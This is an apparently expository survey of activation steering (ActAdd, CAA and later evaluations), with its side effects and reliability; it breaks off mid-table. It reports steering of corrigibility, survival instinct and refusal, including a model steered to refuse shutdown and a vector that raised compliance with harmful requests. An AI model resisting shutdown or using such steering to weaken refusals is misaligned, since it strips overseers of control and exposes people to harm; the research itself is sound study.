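# Activation addition and steering vectors as a way to control language models

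## How a steering vector is made and added

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state partway through its computation. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the user's text stay the same. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave a model the words "I hate you because". Without steering, it continued with an insult, but with a steering vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

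They got that vector from a single pair of words and called the method Activation Addition, or ActAdd. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, extended it to hundreds of pairs and tried it on Llama 2 Chat, a family of chat models whose weights Meta had released. Their version is known as CAA. (Panickssery formerly published as Rimsky, so later papers often cite the paper as Rimsky et al., 2024.) To follow either method, the reader needs to know the terms token, layer, activation and residual stream.

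### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split can depend on capitalization and spacing. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "weddings" whole if a space comes before it, but splits a capitalized "Weddings" with no space before it into "W", "edd" and "ings".

The model then turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, the 2019 OpenAI model that Turner and colleagues used for much of their work, the list has 1,600 entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as computing something from the vector and adding the result back to it. The running vector at each token's position is called the residual stream. "Activations" are all the numbers a model computes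 while it processes a text, including the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts over.

Steering depends on two features of this design. First, each layer adds its output to the stream, so a researcher can add a vector too, and later layers will process it along with everything else. Second, a layer can use the streams at earlier positions, so a change at the first word of a prompt can affect a word the model writes much later.

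### One contrast pair: ActAdd

ActAdd needs a contrast pair, two texts that differ mainly in the property to be steered. For example, the pair could be "Love" and "Hate" when the user's prompt is "I hate you because".

1. Pad the shorter text on the right with spaces until both have the same number of tokens. "Love" and "Hate" are already equal. "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly" are not.
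2. Run the model on "Love" and record the residual stream as it enters some chosen layer *l*. Do the same for "Hate".
3. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position. The difference is the steering vector.
4. Multiply it by a coefficient *c*, which sets the strength. A negative coefficient reverses the direction.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as layer *l*, add the scaled vector to the stream from the first position onward, and let the run continue through the remaining layers.

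In symbols, with *h* for the user's stream at layer *l* and *h*₊ and *h*₋ for the two recordings:

*h*′ = *h* + *c* · (*h*₊ − *h*₋)

The tokenizer puts the same start marker in front of every text, so the two recordings are identical at that position and their difference is zero. Adding "Love" minus "Hate" therefore changes the stream directly only at the word "I". The change affects the rest of the sentence only through attention to that position in later layers.

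The activations recorded for "Love" also encode features unrelated to love, such as the text being one word long or starting with a capital letter. "Hate" has most of these features too, so subtracting its activations removes the shared ones. Turner and colleagues report that "Love" minus a blank text failed to make the model's continuation of "I hate you because" more loving, while "Love" minus "Hate" worked. This is weak evidence for subtracting "Hate", because they ran the failed example at layer 10 with a coefficient of 3 and elsewhere give layer 6 as the best place for the love vector. The missing "Hate" may not be the whole reason the example failed.

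A steering vector can be much larger than the residual stream it is added to. For "Anger" minus "Calm", which worked at a coefficient of 10, Turner and colleagues measured the scaled vector at nearly ten times the size of the stream. They estimated that about 90% of the input to later layers at that position came from the steering vector and the rest from the user's prompt. The model can still use the unmodified streams at the other positions, which may partly explain why its text stays coherent.

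The position in the prompt where the addition starts is also a choice. Turner and colleagues started at the front in all their reported experiments. They found that adding the vector later in the prompt steered more strongly, but that changing the last position reliably broke the syntax.

### Many contrast pairs: CAA

When a steering vector is made from a single pair of prompts, subtraction leaves in unintended differences between them. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling, in how common they are and in which words tend to follow them. Raising the coefficient amplifies all of these differences.

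Panickssery and colleagues deal with this by averaging. Their contrast pairs are multiple-choice questions with an answer letter attached. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang: option A consents, option B declines. The two texts in the pair contain the same question and the same options, and differ only in the final letter. The researchers run the model on both, read the residual stream at the answer letter, and subtract. Then they average over the whole dataset:

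*v* = (1/|*D*|) · Σ [ *a*(*p*, *c*₊) − *a*(*p*, *c*₋) ]

Here *D* is the set of contrast pairs and |*D*| their number, *p* is a question, *c*₊ is the letter of the answer that shows the behavior, *c*₋ is the letter of the opposite answer, and *a* gives the activations at the chosen layer.

It makes sense to look for something like flattery in the letter "A" because the model has already read the question and both options by that point, so the letter amounts to taking a side. When Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 Chat keep writing after a forced answer, it typically justified whichever answer it had been given.

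Averaging the differences across many pairs reduces noise. Each pair's difference can be modeled as a component for the behavior plus a component specific to that question. The behavior component points in the same direction for every pair, so it survives the average. The question-specific components point in different directions and mostly cancel. If they are independent, their average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so using a thousand pairs reduces it to about a thirtieth of its size in a single pair.

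Averaging does not remove an incidental difference that recurs across the questions. If the flattering answer were always "A", the vector would contain a large component for the difference between "A" and "B", and adding more questions would not remove it. Varying which letter goes with the flattering answer does remove it. This matters because Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations always separate by letter, whether or not they also separate by behavior.

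It is less clear how many pairs are enough. CAA used between 290 pairs (for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction) and 1,000 (for sycophancy and hallucination each). Li and colleagues, looking for a truthfulness direction, found that the benefit of adding questions levelled off early, so some behaviors may need far fewer pairs.

CAA also differs from ActAdd in where it adds the vector. ActAdd uses a short sequence of vectors, one per token of the contrast pair, and adds them at the start of the prompt. CAA uses a single vector and adds it at every token position after the user's prompt. Because the raw vectors for different behaviors differ in size, Panickssery and colleagues also rescaled them to a common size, so that a given coefficient means roughly the same thing across behaviors.

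### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, two contrast pairs, and a residual stream with two entries instead of thousands. At the answer letter, the activations are (4, 3) and (2, 1) for the positive texts and (1, 2) for both negative texts.

| | Positive | Negative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Pair 2 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, −1) |
| Mean | | | (2, 0) |

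In both pairs, the behavior raises the first entry. The second entry is +1 in one pair and −1 in the other, which average to zero, so the steering vector is (2, 0).

Suppose that while the model writes a reply, its stream at some position is (5, 4). A coefficient of 1.5 adds (3, 0), which gives (8, 4), and a coefficient of −1.5 gives (2, 4). If we had used only the first pair, a coefficient of 1.5 would have given (9.5, 5.5), which includes a change in the second entry that is unrelated to the behavior.

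### Where the idea came from

The idea of changing meaning by adding vectors predates large language models. In 2013, researchers working on word2vec, a system that assigns a vector to each word, showed that adding and subtracting these vectors could solve some analogies. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Makers of image generators later found vectors they could add to make a generated face smile.

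The term "steering vector" comes from Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, where it meant only a vector that makes a model produce a particular sentence. They froze the weights of a small GPT-2 and used gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce an error) to search for a vector for each target sentence. The search nearly always succeeded for vectors added in the middle layers. They then separately averaged the vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant-review sentences and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the result at twice its size changed "the taste is excellent!" to "the taste is unpleasant." Adding it at one and a half times its size made the model repeat over and over that the taste was bitter.

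That second experiment resembles CAA, except that each vector in the average had to be found by a separate search. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026), a later retrospective, traces the approach to a 2019 version for an older type of network and notes that people now use the term "steering vector" for steering toward a concept as well as toward an exact sentence. The 2019 work also shows that a vector found by search can introduce content the model never represented as a concept, since such a vector could make the network reproduce strings of up to 28 random tokens almost perfectly. ActAdd and CAA avoid this risk because they use only activations that the model produces by itself and have no target sentence.

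The method most closely related to ActAdd was tested on a maze-solving network rather than a language model. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that guides a mouse through mazes toward a piece of cheese. They recorded its activations with and without the cheese in the maze, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Their results show that a vector that works when subtracted may not work when added, and vice versa. Subtracting the cheese vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it did nothing. Adding a second vector, for the top-right corner of the maze, attracted the network to that corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away.

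### Other ways to get a vector

Subtracting averages is the simplest method, but researchers have tried many others. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) groups most of them into methods that take differences, train the vector, or pick it from a learned dictionary. Several entries below involve attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one position to another.

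| Method | Where the vector comes from |
|---|---|
| Inference-Time Intervention | A simple classifier, or probe, for each attention head shows which heads best separate true from false answers; the shift goes into those heads only |
| Representation engineering | The first principal component of many pair differences, roughly the direction along which they vary most |
| Function vectors | Activations of particular attention heads while the model works through examples of a task in its prompt |
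| MELBO | An unsupervised search for vectors that strongly change later layers, with no behavior chosen in advance |
| Gradient training, such as ReFT | Optimization against examples of the wanted output |
| Sparse autoencoders | A second network that breaks activations into many separate features, one of which serves as the direction |

These recipes overlap despite their different names. Inference-Time Intervention uses probes to choose the heads, but Li and colleagues chose the direction to push by comparing options on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their score rewards answers for being both true and informative. The unmodified model scored 30.5%, a random direction 31.2%, and the probe's own direction 34.8%. The difference between the average "true" and average "false" activations scored 42.3%, so they used it. The principal-component method from Zou,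 Phan and colleagues' *Representation Engineering* (2023) also starts from paired differences. Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work in which it gave vectors similar to the simple mean of those differences.

Conditional steering changes when a vector is added, and can be used with vectors made by any method. The program checks the model's internal state to determine whether the current prompt is of the relevant kind, and adds the vector only if it is.

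### What it takes

Making a vector takes little computation. ActAdd and CAA need only forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model, and not the backward passes that training requires. ActAdd needs one contrast pair, and Turner and colleagues found most of theirs within minutes. CAA needs a few hundred labelled questions, after which computing a vector takes about five minutes on a single GPU. Using the vector adds almost no computation, since it takes one addition per position. Li and colleagues point out that a constant shift like theirs can be built permanently into the model's bias terms, the fixed numbers that a layer already adds.

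The harder requirement is being able to read and change activations during a run. Companies that sell a model through an API generally do not allow this, so in practice only those companies and people working with open-weight models can use the method.

No formula gives the best layer and coefficient, so researchers find them by trial and error. Panickssery and colleagues first tried every layer with coefficients of 1 and −1. They chose layer 13 for the smaller Llama 2 model and found 14 or 15 best for the larger one, and only then varied the coefficient. They acknowledge that this order could mislead, because the residual stream grows from layer to layer and the best coefficient might differ between layers. Turner and colleagues usually searched layers 6 to 24 and coefficients from 3 to 20. The love vector worked best at layer 6, and a vector for conspiracy theories at layer 23. They say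 that good settings carry over fairly well between tasks of a similar level of abstraction on the same model. In 2026, Ostermann and colleagues still described steering practice as a matter of custom code and manual tuning.

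## What steering changed and what it damaged

Adding a large enough vector to a model's activations will always change its output. To judge whether the change is useful, a researcher has to measure how much the intended behavior changed and how much else changed with it. The early papers checked these other changes, called off-target effects, much less thoroughly than the intended ones.

### ActAdd on weddings, toxicity and sentiment

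The most detailed ActAdd experiments used a vector for weddings, made from the word "weddings" and a blank text. Turner and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL the opening "I went up to my friend and said" and checked whether the continuation contained words like "bride" or "honeymoon". Without steering, about 2% did. Adding the vector at the first layer already had an effect. It worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of continuations mentioned weddings, and grew weaker in later layers. Weddings may be an easy case. When the researchers tried other one-word topics and had GPT-3.5 judge relevance, steering raised relevance by only 5–20% for most topics and did not raise it for "art".

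They also measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. They took 300,000 web documents, half of which contained wedding words, and divided GPT-2-XL's perplexity with the vector by its perplexity without it, so a ratio below 1 means the vector improved prediction. For comparison, they put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead of using the vector.

| | Vector added | Word prepended |
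|---|---|---|
| Wedding-related sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Other sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

Prepending a word and adding a vector helped about equally on wedding text. On other text, the prepended word made the model 13% worse, while the vector did no harm. This suggests that the vector does something other than add a word to the prompt. A second experiment, in which the researchers took the vectors for "Anger" and "Calm" before any layer had processed them and added the difference at layer 20, supports this. The addition hardly affected the model's tone, whereas the usual vector, recorded at layer 20, made the model abusive. The perplexity comparison is weak evidence that steering beats prompting, though, because a single word with no context is a very poor prompt.

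Turner and colleagues tested toxicity on two Meta models, OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion), steering both with "Love" minus "Hate". The models continued 1,000 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, and an automatic rater scored the results. Toxicity fell from .134 to .112 on OPT, where the best rival method in the comparison reached .122. On LLaMA-3, which was less toxic to begin with, it fell by only 5%, from .114 to .108.

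The paper also claims state-of-the-art results for turning negative text positive. The models continued a film review with the opposite sentiment, and a classifier judged whether they succeeded. PREADD and FUDGE are earlier methods that adjust the model's next-word probabilities directly. Disfluency is the perplexity of the output, measured with a separate model.

| Method | Negative to positive | Disfluency | Positive to negative | Disfluency |
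|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | .445 | 9.4 | .175 | 9.0 |
| OPT, ActAdd | .564 | 21.0 | .432 | 24.2 |
| OPT, PREADD | .624 | 67.1 | .631 | 68.4 |
| FUDGE | .551 | 22.7 | .532 | 25.1 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | .417 | 6.1 | .138 | 5.8 |
| LLaMA-3, ActAdd | .669 | 15.2 | .268 | 8.6 |

The claim depends on ActAdd's score of .669, which came from a newer model than the one PREADD used. On OPT, which both methods used, PREADD did better in both directions. PREADD and FUDGE both beat ActAdd at turning positive text negative. PREADD was much less fluent, but FUDGE beat ActAdd by ten points with almost the same disfluency. Turner and colleagues write that only one method beat ActAdd at this task, and that it was much less fluent. They also report two figures for the gain in positive reviews on OPT, 21 points in an appendix and 12 in the main results.

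The comparison that makes PREADD look far less fluent is unfair. Turner and colleagues copied PREADD's numbers from the original paper, where the model could sample any word. Their own models sampled only from the few most likely words at each step, which lowers perplexity with or without steering. The two papers also used different models to score fluency.

The comparison between ActAdd and the unsteered model does not have this problem. In that comparison, steering roughly doubled disfluency (the range was 1.5 to 2.7 times). Some of that increase is unavoidable, because a positive ending to a scathing review is surprising even when a person writes it.

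### Where ActAdd failed

Turner and colleagues published two other failures besides that of "Love" without "Hate". They tried to teach GPT-2-XL a rule by subtracting "I can say goose" from a sentence saying that a scream follows every mention of the word goose. The model rambled about dying and did not follow the rule. A wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 produced text about weddings, but in broken sentences.

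Some successes did not carry over to another model. With a vector made from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France", GPT-2-XL wrote that people go to the Vatican to see the tower. With the same method, the 13-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA still wrote that they go to Paris. The anger vector also failed on that model, as did one meant to stop it from describing injuries. The published examples are also a favorable selection, because the researchers tried various contrast pairs and showed the most compelling of three completions for each.

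To look for off-target damage, the researchers tested factual knowledge with 29,774 fill-in sentences from ConceptNet, such as "A salad spinner is used to remove", where the answer is "water". Steering had a negligible effect on how often the right word was among the model's top guesses. But they ran this test only with the wedding vector on GPT-2-XL, so it provides little evidence about a vector as large as the one for anger. They did not test reasoning.

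### CAA on seven behaviors

Panickssery and colleagues used CAA to steer behaviors that matter for AI safety, whereas earlier work had steered topics and moods. They made vectors for seven such behaviors and tested each on 50 new questions. In the multiple-choice version, the score is the average probability that the model gives to the answer showing the behavior. In the free-form version, GPT-4 rates the model's reply from 0 to 10. Each cell below gives the results at coefficients of −1, 0 and +1.

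| Behavior | Multiple choice, 13B model | Free-form, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | .20 / .22 / .39 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | .45 / .57 / .83 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | .42 / .54 / .78 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Myopic reward (preferring a small reward now) | .44 / .49 / .66 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | .28 / .35 / .63 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
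| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of truth) | .56 / .63 / .60 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | .56 / .78 / .86 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

Steering worked well on corrigibility. The vector moved the score a long way in both directions, and the effect carried over from choosing a lettered answer to writing a reply. The hallucination vector also affected written answers. In one example, the 7B model was asked about the traditional filling of Mexican tacos made from the pages of old books. It invented a name for the dish and listed its ingredients when the vector was added at a coefficient of 2, but objected that tacos are not made of paper when the vector was subtracted.

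Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score, but adding it also lowered the score slightly. The paper's summary is therefore too strong in claiming that adding the vectors increased all seven behaviors and subtracting them decreased all seven.

Refusal is the most worrying case for anyone relying on multiple-choice tests. On the 7B model, changing the refusal vector's coefficient from −1 to +1 raised the multiple-choice score from .42 to .89 but hardly changed GPT-4's ratings of the written answers. Using larger coefficients was not an easy fix, because Panickssery and colleagues found that they made the text worse and so limited the range.

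The "survival instinct" label is also misleading, because a higher score on the free-form test means less of a survival instinct. The researchers told GPT-4 to give 10 to a reply that was comfortable with being shut down and 0 to one that resisted. When they added the vector at a coefficient of 2, the model invited the user to unplug it. When they subtracted the vector, the model refused.

### What CAA cost in general ability

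Panickssery and colleagues checked for damage with MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. They took ten questions from each subject, cut each to two options, and measured the average probability that the 13B model gave to the right answer. The average was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. They concluded that steering did not significantly affect performance.

With two options, however, random guessing scores .50. The unsteered model scored only .13 above that, so a fall to .57 removes almost half of its margin. The worst results came from directions a developer might well choose: subtracting hallucination (.57), subtracting sycophancy (.58) and adding refusal (.59). Adding corrigibility left the score at .64. The paper gives no error bars, so differences of .01 or .02 may be noise, but a loss of .06 over 570 questions deserves more concern than it got.

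Subtracting the sycophancy vector had one small benefit. It raised the 13B model's score on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from .60 to .62. Adding the vector lowered the score to .57.

### A stricter test of CAA

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, November 2026) reported a much more careful test of the same seven behaviors on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Raj fixed the acceptable damage first, instead of choosing a coefficient and then checking for damage.

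Raj first found the layer where steering changed the behavior most, then tried coefficients from −2 to 2 at that layer. Raj picked the coefficient with the largest effect among those that kept the loss within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). The loss had to stay within the limit even at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval. Raj then tested the same setting on new questions, where it had to move the behavior in the intended direction and stay within the limit again.

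With four models, seven behaviors and two directions, there were 56 cases for each budget.

| Allowed loss | Cases where any steering fit the budget | Survived on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The percentages leave out cases where the best choice was not to steer. With those included, only 9 of 56 cases gave a usable setting under the strictest limit, a 1-point loss of capability. Of the 24 settings chosen under that limit, 23 still changed the behavior on new questions, but 15 exceeded the limit. Raj acknowledges that with around 1,500 questions per test, chance alone can produce a 1-point drop, so some of these failures may not reflect real damage.

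The behavioral effects were almost the same on new questions. Across all 109 distinct settings, the probability of the target answer shifted by an average of .125 on the questions used for selection and .124 on new ones.

Raj also tested whether the vectors' directions mattered. Random vectors had almost no average effect on the behavior, whether they matched the real vector in size or in how much they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. This rules out the possibility that any equally strong disturbance would have worked. A third control used the original contrast pairs but swapped the positive and negative labels at random. Its average effect was also near zero, but individual shuffled vectors sometimes did quite well, and the real vector clearly beat them in only 72.5% of the settings. This can happen because a shuffled average can by chance keep some of the behavior's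 direction, which rescaling then enlarges.

Staying within budget on three tests did not protect other abilities. Raj took the settings chosen under the 3-point budget and ran them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that the model must work through in writing. Accuracy fell by an average of 10 percentage points. The exact drop is uncertain because Raj used only 64 problems, so 10 points amounts to six or seven problems. In 42 of the 56 cases, the confidence interval included zero loss. Every case used the same problems, so the average is less reliable than one from 56 independent experiments. Still, losses tended to be larger where the vector was larger relative to the residual stream, as one would expect if steering caused them. Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose, by 6.6% on average, and followed the size of the vector more closely than the GSM8K losses did.

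On GSM8K the model writes a chain of steps, with the vector added at every one, so small errors have more chances to build up than on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, where it chooses among given answers. This may explain why the damage did not show up on those three tests.

Free-form answers were uneven again. Raj had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rate replies to 24 prompts per behavior on a scale from 0 to 4, without telling it which replies were steered.

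| Behavior | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behavior that steering could both increase and reduce. The refusal vector could reduce refusals but not increase them, and steering against hallucination produced slightly more of it. When the refusal vector was subtracted on Llama 3.1, the model could not finish its answer on 7 of 24 prompts, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Raj excluded these prompts from the ratings, so the refusal figures leave out the worst failures.

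Other methods besides CAA also do more damage as steering gets stronger. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, combining eleven measures of language quality, ability and safety into one side-effect score. For most methods with adjustable strength, side effects increased as the target concept became more present in the output. Weak steering sometimes improved an off-target score, but the improvement disappeared or reversed when they steered in the opposite direction. Steering vectors therefore seem to carry other concepts along with the intended one, as well as disturbing the model generally.

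### Limiting the damage

The clearest example of steering one behavior and also changing another involves corrigibility, which CAA steered well. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, added a CAA corrigibility vector to three models with a coefficient of 2, then sent them 1,073 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests the models complied with, weighted so that groups of similar requests count equally.

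| Model | Unsteered | CAA | CAA with STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.4% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2% | 25.8% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.9% | 32.8% | 12.3% |

On the smallest model, the vector raised the corrigibility score only from 77% to 80%, while compliance with harmful requests quadrupled. Testing only corrigibility and MMLU would not have revealed that increase. The vector may encode something closer to general obedience, which would include both accepting a developer's corrections and complying with a criminal's requests.

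Yu and colleagues' remedy, STR, replaces the feed-forward block (the part that processes each position separately) at the layer that receives the vector with a wider network in which few units are active at once. They trained this network to respond to steering toward corrigibility, to answer harmful requests under steering as the original model would without it, and otherwise to behave like the original. They then froze it and made a new CAA vector inside it. This removed most of the added compliance with harmful requests on the two Gemma models and all of it on Llama. Corrigibility still improved on all three models, though by about a point less on Llama and the smaller Gemma.

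The final test used harmful requests from datasets that the researchers had not used in training, so the protection is not just memorized. But it covers only the behavior they chose to protect, and it requires the kind of training that steering was supposed to avoid.

### Predicting the damage

Developers need to know which behaviors steering puts at risk before they can protect them. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of up to 52 behaviors affected a list of 67, including concision, thoroughness and various safety behaviors, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. This required generating about 128,000 texts per model and having another model score each text on every behavior.

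Between a third and a half of all pairs showed a significant effect, so steering one behavior typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, while random vectors moved scores by about 0.007. Much of this followed one pattern, in which steering tended to make the model either more elaborate or more terse and many other scores moved accordingly.

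Researchers often try to predict side effects from the cosine similarity of two steering vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. Ong and colleagues found that this explained at most 19% of the variation. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't capture cases where steering toward A affects B differently than steering toward B affects A, which are common. On the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Raj similarly found that, for the seven CAA behaviors, cosine similarity weakly predicted the direction of a side effect but did not predict its size.

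The method that Ong and colleagues propose needs only one to two thousand ordinary, unsteered texts. From these they learn a matrix *W* that estimates how a change at the steering layer will look a few layers later, and a probe *r* for each behavior, which is a direction that indicates how strongly a text shows it. The predicted effect of steering behavior *i* on behavior *j* is then

*M*ᵢⱼ = ⟨*W* *v*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ⟩

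where *v*ᵢ is the steering vector and the brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when the two directions agree. A positive result means that behavior *j* should increase.

Among the 10% of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68–78% of the time, against 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at finding the largest effects than an average of how much each behavior had moved under other vectors, but computing that average requires the measurements that the method is meant to avoid. The method can help a developer decide which behaviors to test first, but it cannot replace the tests, because even its strongest predictions get the direction wrong roughly a quarter of the time.

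## Reliability, and comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

The CAA scores above and Raj's scores are averages over many questions. An average can rise even if steering pushes many individual answers the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore measured the effect of CAA on each question separately.

### Questions where steering backfires

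The researchers steered two chat models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14b-chat, using 40 sets of two-option questions. Most of the sets came from a collection that a language model had written to test other models' traits and opinions. One set tests whether a model believes that humans are not watching it.

For each question they measured how strongly the model preferred the target answer:

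preference = logit(target answer) − logit(other answer)

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. They recorded the preference at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. A slope of 2 means each unit of the coefficient raises the preference by 2, and a negative slope means steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

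An average slope can mislead. Suppose half of the questions have a slope of +3 and the other half a slope of −1. The mean is +1, but steering moves half of the answers the wrong way. If the model gives the target answer a probability of 50% on every question before steering, a coefficient of 1 raises it to 95% on the first half and lowers it to 27% on the second. The average probability still rises to 61%.

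In several datasets, steering backfired on almost half of the questions. Corrigibility was one of the better cases, with most slopes near a single high value. For myopic reward, the slopes fell into two clusters, so few questions have a slope near CAA's average for that behavior. For many behaviors, even the median slope was so low that Tan and colleagues call them unsteerable.

The answer format explained part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters "A" and "B", and "Yes" and "No" where they applied, but steering still worked better when the target answer had a particular letter or word: "B" for corrigibility, "A" for a dataset about self-awareness, and "Yes" more often than "No". An ordinary bias toward the letter "A" would raise the whole line without changing its slope, so correcting for that bias does not remove this effect. In many datasets, most of the variation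 had no known cause.

### Changed prompts

A developer makes a vector from one set of prompts and then uses it on whatever users type. To simulate this, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior being steered, either in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or before the user's question. The vectors that worked best on the original prompts mostly still worked best on the new ones. The rank correlation between steerability on the original and new prompts, where 1 means an identical ranking, was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. But steering was weaker on average with the new prompts, and a few vectors lost much of their effect.

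Steering vectors carried over better from one prompt to another when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The correlation was weak, but it is unhelpful for developers, who mostly want to steer a model toward behavior it does not already show.

Steerability also depended more on the behavior than on the model. Datasets that were easy to steer on Llama tended to be easy to steer on Qwen (rank correlation 0.769), even though the models differ in size and training. This suggested that failures might be predictable from the data.

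### Predicting which vectors will fail

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for signs of unreliable steering in the activations used to compute a CAA vector, with 36 of these datasets and Llama-2-7b-chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual contrast pairs pointed in similar directions. In the worked example earlier, the differences (3, 1) and (1, −1) have cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.71 with their average, (2, 0). Both would be 1 if the differences pointed in exactly the same direction.

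Steering was also more reliable when the positive and negative activations were further apart along the vector. Seven styles of training prompt gave vectors with different directions but similar performance, and a behavior that was hard to steer with one style tended to be hard to steer with the others.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

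ratio = |*v*|² / (scatter of positive activations + scatter of negative activations)

Here |*v*| is the length of the steering vector, and scatter is the total variance within each group. In the worked example, the squared length is 4, and the positive activations have a scatter of 2 and the negative ones a scatter of 0, so the ratio is 2. Across models, datasets and layers, the ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation.

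This check takes almost no extra computation, because a developer already has the activations after making the vector. Developers can use it to identify vectors that are likely to be weak before testing them. But it predicts only the average slope for a dataset, so it can't identify which questions steering will backfire on. Bhattarai and Alhanai also used only multiple-choice questions, and the results for CAA's refusal vector showed that such questions can reveal little about written answers.

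### Function and task vectors on many models

Most steering papers report results for only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested two related methods, function vectors and task vectors, on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Both methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt. Function vectors come from selected attention heads. A task vector is the model's internal state after reading five examples, which the researcher substitutes for the model's state on a new prompt without examples. The 11 tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating single words.

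Da Silva and colleagues compared function vectors and task vectors with each model's own accuracy when given five examples in the prompt. With default settings, function vectors reached 90% of that accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching for the best layer, strength and number of heads in each case raised this share to 52%, but in about a quarter of the combinations function vectors still failed to reach even half of the five-example accuracy. Task vectors reached the 90% level in 35% of the combinations. The study found no architectural feature that explained which models would respond.

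### CAA against prompts and fine-tuning

A developer can also change a model's behavior by prompting it or by fine-tuning it, which means training its weights further on examples. Panickssery and colleagues compared CAA with both.

Multiple-choice tests of the 13B model compared the vector with a system prompt that asked for the behavior. The vector alone scored higher on four of the seven behaviors and lower on the other three. Adding the vector to the prompt raised the prompt's score on five behaviors and lowered it on sycophancy and refusal. For myopic reward, the vector scored .66, the prompt .81, and the two together .94.

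At least one of these prompts was poor, since asking the model to hallucinate lowered its hallucination score slightly. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have had a larger effect. They consider it an advantage of CAA that it avoids trial and error in writing prompts, but CAA also requires trial and error to find a layer and a coefficient.

For fine-tuning, they trained the 7B model to pick one of the two answer letters on the same questions they used for the vectors. GPT-4 then rated written answers as before. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for pushing against the behavior and the second is for pushing toward it.

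| Behavior | Unmodified | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 4.28 / 5.66 | 0.00 / 8.86 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 2.30 / 4.70 | 1.60 / 6.49 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 2.60 / 3.84 | 3.96 / 5.12 |
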